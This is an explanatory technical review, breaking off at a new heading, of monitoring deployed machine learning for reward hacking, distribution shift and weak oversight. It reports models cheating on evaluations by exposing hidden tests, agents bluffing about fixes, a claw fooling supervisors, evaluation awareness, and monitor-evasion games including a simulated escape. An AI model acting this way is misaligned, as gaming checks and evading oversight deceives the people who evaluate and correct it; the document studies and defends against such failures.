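# Monitoring and Testing Deployed Machine Learning for Reward Hacking, Distribution Shift and Weak Oversight

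## The three failure classes and the terms used to measure them

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data instead of rules that a programmer writes. A developer picks a model, training data and a score, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model until the score is good. Lenders use such systems to rate borrowers, hospitals to predict which patients will deteriorate, robotaxi companies to drive, and software firms to write and run code.

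A good score in development does not guarantee good behaviour after deployment. A system may score well by using a strategy that its designers did not intend and would reject, which is called reward hacking. It may receive data unlike its training or test data, which is called distribution shift. The people in charge may also be unable to check its work well enough, because there is too much of it or it is too expensive or difficult to judge. Supervision that stays reliable under those conditions is called scalable oversight.

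Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, traced each problem to a different point at which a design can go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective. The designer may have a sound way of judging results, such as asking a person, but be able to afford it only now and then. Or the objective may be right while the training data are too few or too unlike the conditions of use. (Their list had two further entries, harmful side effects and unsafe exploration, which concern what a system breaks on the way to its goal and what it risks while learning.)

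"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it could switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. This is reward hacking, because the robot raises its proxy reward, a measurable score standing in for what the designers want, without cleaning. The robot should also bin a sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside. The dependable check is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but they won't tolerate being asked very often, so oversight is weak. Under distribution shift, the robot might use harsh cleaning materials in an office after learning that they work well on factory floors, or try to wash a pet with soap the first time it meets one.

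### The same failures in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking now makes it harder to measure what AI models can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) when those attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these measurements robust, and added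 that prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had a right to review the post before publication, but METR reported that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Waymo's robotaxis may be an example of distribution shift. In spring 2026, the Alphabet-owned company recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). One car had entered a flooded road in San Antonio during severe weather. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and sent out an interim software update while it worked on a full remedy. The regulator's filing described a software defect. Attributing the defect to a rarity of floods in the training data is an inference, since a badly chosen rule could produce the same behaviour. *Waymo Issues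 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes later recalls covering all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. It is similarly unclear whether distribution shift caused those failures.

Waymo also had a case in which oversight could not keep up with demand. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to the congestion. The company had designed the checks for its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. This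 is Waymo's own explanation, and it may be incomplete, because the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### Three kinds of distribution shift

X stands for the inputs a model receives and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a lender, X is the information on the application form and Y is whether the borrower defaults. P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, P(Y) describes how common default is, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a given kind of applicant defaults. The joint distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each kind of shift by which of these factors changes.

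In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a lender may get more young applicants, but young applicants are as likely to repay as before. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as another example. But if prices rise along with wages, a given income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so P(Y|X) changes too.

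Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). In lending, for example, defaults might become more frequent while the distribution of applicant features stays the same among defaulters and among non-defaulters. By Bayes' rule, every applicant's odds of default then rise by the same factor. A model that was accurate before the shift will still rank applicants correctly, but its predicted probabilities of default will be too low.

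Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a recession or a new loan policy can turn formerly safe applicants into risky ones. The inputs may look the same as before, so a check that compares only old and new inputs can miss the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept drift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

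Researchers use these terms differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that data-stream researchers often call any change "concept drift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in P(X) covariate drift, and reserves "pure" for cases where P(Y|X) does not change. The narrow definitions matter because the remedies depend on them. Under covariate shift, engineers can estimate performance in use by weighting each old example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Amodei and colleagues warned that these weights vary wildly when the two distributions are far apart. They also called the method's assumption that P(Y|X) has not changed untestable, since a deployed system rarely comes with labelled outcomes.

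### How one failure leads to another

Reward hacking and distribution shift occur together in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference model. The learned score is r̂ = u + e, where u is the answer's true worth and e is the reward model's error. Training increases r̂, and an increase in e raises it as much as an equal increase in u, so training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

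Training often pushes the model toward answers of a kind that was rare or absent in the comparison data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, therefore holds that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the reward model has to be right about the outputs that training will favor, and its test set contains few of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". Unlike the floods a robotaxi encounters, this shift comes from the training itself.

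*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the divergence in a controlled run. The run trained a model on medical questions, using its score against a rubric (a list of written grading criteria) as the proxy, and tracked a separate "gold" score on a harder set of health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score then kept climbing to 72% while the gold score fell, and by step 600 the model was worse than it had been at step 240.

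Weak oversight lets such failures through. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and the supervisors, who saw only the camera's view, gave it high reward because it seemed to be grasping the ball. The paper also argues that penalising the hacks supervisors catch may teach a system subtler ones, and that supervisors would struggle to tell this apart from real improvement.

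Supervisors miss errors caused by distribution shift for a different reason. Many organisations send a case to a person only when the model is unsure, but a model can be both wrong and highly confident on unfamiliar data. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a mistaken diagnosis so confident that nobody flags it for inspection.

Checks that are easy to run also give a model something to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what they exploit: surface features (such as length), shortcuts hidden behind plausible reasoning, the judge that assigns the score, or the tests, logs and tools around the task. A hack that rewrites the tests or logs damages what people would use to detect it.

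### Testing, monitoring and the parts of a monitor

Testing is done before release on inputs the tester chooses, so the tester can stage a rare danger, repeat it and know the right answer in advance. Once the system is in use, the people monitoring it see what users really do, but they have to take inputs as they come and usually don't know which outputs were right.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need both testing and monitoring. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions, and the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise a test or reason that they may be in one. They may therefore behave differently outside tests. METR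 acknowledged a related limit on its own work, which is that an evaluator who sees a model only before release can't establish whether training has made it better behaved or merely better at evading the developer's monitoring.

Detection reveals that a failure is happening, while mitigation makes failures rarer or less harmful. A trip wire is a detector: a deliberately planted weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone. Amodei and colleagues state that trip wires do not solve reward hacking and that a capable system might recognize one as a trap. Averaging several reward models is a mitigation. It keeps any single model's errors from dominating but does not detect reward hacking when it happens.

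Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a terminal or a browser over many steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. It may include a chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts.

A monitor is any program, model or person that reviews this material and flags suspect cases. One common type is the model judge, a language model that grades outputs or trajectories against written criteria. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal numerical states, so it does not depend on what that model writes. A held-out test is a check that the system could not see or optimise against, used to measure what the visible score misses. The gold score in the medical experiment was a held-out test.

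### Why most flags are false

Three numbers describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common bad cases are, so long as the cases themselves stay alike. Precision does. With b for the share of cases that are bad:

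precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 bad sessions and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 good ones. Its precision is therefore 900 out of 10,899, or only about 8%, so a reviewer will find an average of one bad session in every twelve flagged.

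On a test set where half the sessions are bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. The drop to 8% is label shift affecting the monitor itself, and it is why a precision figure means little without the base rate. To raise precision to 50% at the real base rate, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate about elevenfold, to 0.009%.

Few monitors can do that cheaply enough to run on every session, so review is usually staged. A cheap monitor screens everything, a slower and more expensive one examines only the sessions the first flagged, and people read those that remain. If the second monitor in the invented service keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, people receive about 1,010 sessions, of which 810 are bad. Precision rises to 80%, but overall recall falls to 81%, because the second monitor discards some of the bad sessions the first one caught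 and cannot recover any it missed. The 2% is probably optimistic, because the false flags are the harmless sessions that look most like bad ones, and the second monitor may misjudge them for the same reasons as the first.

Staging does not catch the 100 bad sessions that the first monitor missed. They make up about 1 in 100,000 of the nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, so a random audit of 10,000 unflagged sessions would most likely find none. An operator can measure precision fairly easily by reading the flagged sessions, but recall in real use remains largely a guess.

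### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence support claims about monitoring, and each suits a different question. Theory can establish whether any method could detect a failure under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments test whether a given method catches failures that researchers planted or can score independently, so recall can be calculated, though planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. Replayed traffic, meaning recorded requests run through a new model, indicates how the model would handle real requests but not how users would react to its answers.

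Observing real use can provide an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, to the extent that the monitor can detect it. Field studies are needed to determine whether a deployed tool changes decisions or outcomes, for instance in a hospital. Incident reports establish that a failure can happen and often how. They seldom give a rate because they leave out the cases where the failure was avoided, such as cars that stopped before entering a flooded road. Surveys and interviews record what organisations report doing, which may differ from what they do.

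## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Theorists have mostly studied reward hacking, distribution shift and weak oversight separately, but their main results have a similar form. In each case, two situations can produce the same evidence even though they differ in what the monitor is supposed to detect. Telling them apart requires either more information, such as a held-out test or some true labels, or an assumption that rules one of them out.

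### When a proxy reward is hackable

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stochastic policy may choose at random, for example taking one action 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

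J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a bug report by fixing the bug, admitting that it can't, or bluffing that it has. The proxy is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The users value a fix at 2, an honest admission at 1 and a bluff at 0.

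| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always fix | 1 | 2 |
| Always admit failure | 0 | 1 |
| Always bluff | 0 | 0 |
| Fix 20% of the time, bluff 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If only the first three policies are available, the pair is unhackable because the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it gives admissions and bluffs the same score. Adding the fourth policy, a random mixture of two of the others, makes the pair hackable because switching to it from always admitting failure raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.2 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.4.

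Giving admissions a score of 0.6 would make the proxy rank the three original policies correctly, but it could still misrank others. An agent that fixes 55% of bugs and bluffs about the rest has a proxy score of 0.55 and a true value of 1.1. Switching to always admitting failure raises the proxy score to 0.6 but lowers the true value to 1. Only a score of exactly 0.5 for admissions would be safe, because the proxy would then be half the true value for every policy.

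Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, policies of equal value lie on a flat surface. When the proxy's surface and the true reward's surface cross at an angle, some policy near the crossing is better on one measure and worse on the other than a policy at the crossing.

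### What restricting the policies changes

This argument works for any set of policies that has some volume in that space. Skalse and colleagues showed that this includes the set of policies with nearly the best possible score and the set of policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation, so considering only the policies in either set does not avoid the problem.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. That doesn't make one easy to find. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a proxy can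 safely omit rooms as long as their total value is no more than that of any single room it includes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. This yields an unhackable pair, but the guarantee covers only the comparison between those two policies. A team that picks one of ten finished models also chooses from a finite set and can run a held-out test on each. Training is much closer to the theorem's setting, because the optimiser adjusts the probabilities of actions continuously.

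Skalse and colleagues infer that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it. But training may not produce a hack, because the definition counts any two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach them. It even counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead and so gets a low proxy reward but a high true reward. The proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

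The theorem is about reward functions, but the table also shows what a monitor would miss if it tracked only the proxy score. When that score rises from 0 to 0.2, the true value has risen by 0.4 if the agent used to bluff every time, but fallen by 0.6 if it used to admit failure. Wang and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that language models exploit the same kind of ambiguity, since a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

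Some detectors avoid the ambiguity by using the true reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and two of them use it. One tracks the ratio of proxy reward to true reward, and the other tracks their correlation. This is possible in games and simulations, where researchers can define a true objective and compute it for every episode. Few deployed systems have such a measure, and a developer who had one that was easy to compute would probably train on it directly.

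### Why unlabelled inputs do not determine accuracy

A lender sees today's applications long before it learns who will default. Suppose its model predicts default for applicants with a short credit history and repayment for those with a long one. The table shows the lender's records for 1,000 old loans and two possible scenarios for 1,000 new ones.

| | Old loans | New loans, world A | New loans, world B |
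|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| of whom default | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Long history | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| of whom default | 80 | 60 | 240 |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 78% | 72% |

The new applications are identical in both worlds, so the lender cannot compute any statistic from them that distinguishes the two. But of the 600 applicants the model predicts will repay, 60 default in world A and 240 in world B.

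World A is a covariate shift. Applicants with short histories have become more common, but the default rate is still 60% for short histories and 10% for long ones. World B is a label shift. Defaults have risen from 20% of loans to 60%, but 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers still have short histories. Without any assumption about the shift, the model's accuracy on these applicants could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the relation between credit history and default might have changed in any way.

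*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating accuracy without new labels. Even if an engineer perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, they can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if those facts, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Collecting more unlabelled data therefore can't solve the problem. It also follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Two shifts can produce the same available data but different accuracies, and a method that gives the right answer for one must then be wrong for the other.

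Either assumption lets the lender estimate the model's accuracy on new applicants. Under covariate shift, the lender can use the frequency weights described earlier, which are 400/200 = 2 for short histories and 600/800 = 0.75 for long ones. The model got 120 short-history loans and 720 long-history loans right in the old data, so the estimate is 2 × 120 + 0.75 × 720 = 780 correct out of 1,000. This works only if every kind of new applicant also appears in the old data.

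Under label shift, the lender must first infer the new default rate, d. Since 60% of defaulters, 10% of repayers and 40% of the new applicants have short histories, 0.6d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.4 and d = 0.6. Each defaulter then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each repayer 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Applying these weights to the 120 correct predictions for defaulters and 720 for repayers gives 3 × 120 + 0.5 × 720 = 720 correct. If short histories were equally common among defaulters and repayers, the equation would have no unique solution and the lender could not infer d.

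Any dashboard that shows "estimated accuracy" without fresh labels relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not the vendor states it. An alarm about changed inputs doesn't establish that accuracy has fallen. Accuracy estimates made without fresh labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues went on to build an estimator that did well on many benchmarks, while acknowledging that it must fail under some shifts. The lender can also distinguish world A from world B without thousands of labels. Among 50 randomly chosen applicants with long histories, it should expect about 5 defaults in world A and 20 in world B, although it may have to wait months to count them.

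### Debate as a source of extra information

A supervisor who can't check a difficult answer may be unable to tell a correct one from a well-written wrong one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes getting the missing information from a second AI system. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates provide the training signal, and the trained system can answer questions without a debate.

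"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination, because the debate follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which the paper describes as an empirical question for any particular setting.

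"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If it checks a solution proposed by one AI system, it can handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. With optimal debaters and polynomially many turns, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

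Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can settle a question about a billion numbers with some addition and subtraction and one easy test.

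*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of the transcript the judge has to read. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of queries to the transcript needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of queries. This is encouraging if human time is the main constraint, but the result doesn't cover how long a person would need to answer each query.

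The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They worry that people may believe whatever fits their existing views or misjudge inferences involving concepts they don't understand, and that training may not settle on honest play. An engineer can infer from the theorem that a judge's inability to solve a problem doesn't by itself rule out supervising answers to it, but the theorem gives no error rate for a human judge and two real language models.

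### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail without the assumption of unlimited computing power, because a debater may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must be able to tell which half of the range contains the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, credited to Beth Barnes, where he can't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false. Alice still divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains one. Neither debater can tell which of these claims is false without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

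The judge can't tell this apart from an honest argument in which Bob finds no flaw because there isn't one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Barnes also saw such dishonest arguments arise naturally in earlier experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. An honest debater can win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. Much of debate's appeal was that nobody had to do this. For a large code change, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

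In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gets a reward proportional to his error if she is right about the direction, and a penalty if she is wrong. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until the human judge checks the last one directly.

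Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw to stop her from benefiting from obfuscation.

The method also requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim produces an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. If ten steps must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the argument fails. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies in a literature find a drug effective, and the claim that most studies find it effective has ρ = 4. Arguments that combine many independent pieces of evidence therefore suit the method better than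 long mathematical proofs.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, the theorem guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. For any strategy she uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times her share of correct answers, plus a small error. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much he needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method needs each split to have few subclaims.

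When Alice's only arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is a safe way to fail, but it means that some correct answers will lose. The guarantee is also an average over questions and does not promise a correct verdict in any particular debate. Perhaps most important for an engineer, the theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists without giving a way to build him. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and the authors note that nobody could actually run it. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is an open question. (An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.)

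### A model of weak supervisors and strong systems

The debate theorems give conditions for success but no probabilities. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate them by treating oversight as a game between a supervisor, the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, the Houdini. They gave each an Elo rating, as in chess:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

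A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini opponent wins about 9% of the time. The ratings measure skill at a single oversight game. In the model, this skill stays flat while a system is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once further ability no longer helps. The slopes may differ between Guards and Houdinis, so a general improvement in AI can favour either side.

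In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the analysis multiplies the steps' probabilities. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability. If neither role has an advantage between equally able models, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or only 6% together. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58% of the time. Adding levels of supervision helps only when the task already favours the supervisor, and even then only up to a point, since dividing the same gap into three steps lowers the probability to 56%.

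Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games between language models. For a 400-point gap in general ability, it predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the Guard looks for backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

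An engineer shouldn't read these percentages as the chance of controlling a real system. The experiments used models that were told to play the deceptive role, took chatbot ratings as a rough measure of general ability, and tested only single steps of oversight. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the steps as independent, although successive supervisors, like the staged monitors described earlier, may make the same mistakes. It is more useful to measure how quickly supervisors and evaders each improve on a given task before adding more levels of supervision. This requires tasks on which the engineer already knows which side won. Applying the results to stronger systems, or to tasks where nobody can tell which side won, then requires assuming that the same trend continues.

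## Experiments on detecting distribution shift without labels

Labels often arrive months after a prediction, so most monitoring of predictive models starts with the inputs, which an engineer can compare with older inputs the same day. Inputs alone can't show whether accuracy has fallen, as the lending example showed. But experiments can measure how often an alarm coincides with a loss of accuracy and how often a harmless change triggers an alarm.

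### Comparing one feature at a time

Credit-risk teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The engineer divides a feature such as income into bins, then compares each bin's share of the old cases, q, with its share of the new ones, p:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose three income bins held 50%, 30% and 20% of old applicants and hold 40%, 30% and 30% of new ones. The first bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the population stability index, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, for a total of about 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the customary rule that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so this shift would not trigger an alarm.

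But suppose the model gets 5% of cases wrong in each of the first two bins and 40% wrong in the third. Its overall error was 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% before the shift and is now 15.5%, which is 29% more mistakes. The table adds a second shift, in which applicants move only between the two bins where the model does well.

| | Bin 1 (5% error) | Bin 2 (5% error) | Bin 3 (40% error) | PSI | Overall error |
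|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old applicants | 50% | 30% | 20% | | 12% |
| Harmful shift | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.063 | 15.5% |
| Harmless shift | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.204 | 12% |

The harmless shift has an index three times as large, because the formula doesn't account for where the model makes its mistakes. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2 instead of 0.25, so the harmless shift would count as significant under its threshold but small under the 0.25 threshold.

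Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. If nothing had changed and the lender compared two samples of 50 applicants across three bins, chance would produce an average index of about 0.08. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the average would be about 0.0004. The index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one sample.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't need bins. For each value z, it compares the share of old cases at or below z with the share of new cases at or below z, and takes the largest gap:

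Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In the harmful shift above, the cumulative shares go from 50%, 80% and 100% to 40%, 70% and 100%, so the largest gap, Z, is 0.1. For a continuous feature, a gap of that size becomes significant at the 5% level once each sample has about 370 cases. With 10,000 cases in each sample, a gap of 0.02 is enough, so a busy service will get significant results from trivial changes.

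An engineer who tests many features will also get false alarms by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 features and a 5% level, at least one test must have a p-value below 0.0016 to signal a shift.

### Comparing whole samples

Tests on single features can miss a change in how the features combine. Ages and incomes might each look the same as last year, for instance, although the high incomes now belong to younger applicants. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete inputs instead. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

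MMD² = average κ between pairs of old inputs + average κ between pairs of new inputs − 2 × average κ between an old and a new input

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 across them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the engineer pools the inputs, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

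In a classifier two-sample test, the engineer trains a second model, the domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones, using half the data for training and half for testing. If the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, the classifier should get about 50% right. With 100 test inputs split equally between old and new, 59 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed some images from one class, or made adversarial changes designed to fool the model. They counted how often each test detected a shift at the 5% significance level. Some tests ran on the raw pixels and others on a compressed version of each image, such as the deployed model's predicted probabilities.

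| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's own outputs worked best on average, and it is convenient because any deployed classifier already produces them. However, the number of images this method needed depended heavily on the size of the shift. It reached a 54% detection rate with only 20 images for large shifts, but needed 10,000 to reach that rate for small ones.

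Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the old data were photographs of objects taken from one range of angles, and the new data were taken from the opposite range. The tests flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even flagged MNIST's standard split into training and test data, where the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set.

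To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues obtained true labels for the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identified as new, and measured the deployed model's accuracy on them. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. The method is a heuristic because the most unusual inputs may be harder to classify than the rest, but it focuses limited labelling on the inputs where problems are most likely.

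### Scoring single inputs

Tests on batches are no use to an operator who wants to withhold one doubtful prediction. For that, engineers score each input. The simplest score is the model's highest predicted probability, max P(y|x), with a low value treated as a warning. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Let z be the model's internal features for the input, μ_c the average features of training class c, and Σ their covariance matrix:

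d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distances in directions where the training data vary little. A relative version subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together, to reduce the weight of features irrelevant to the classes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither model uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an input is out of distribution. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 makes the model uncertain, even if the training set contained many such digits. A model that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may assign a fox to one of them with 99% probability. Feature distance can also fail, because a network trained to separate known classes can discard the details that make a new input unusual. According to Li and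 colleagues, larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers don't remove these errors.

### Estimating prevalence from a confusion matrix

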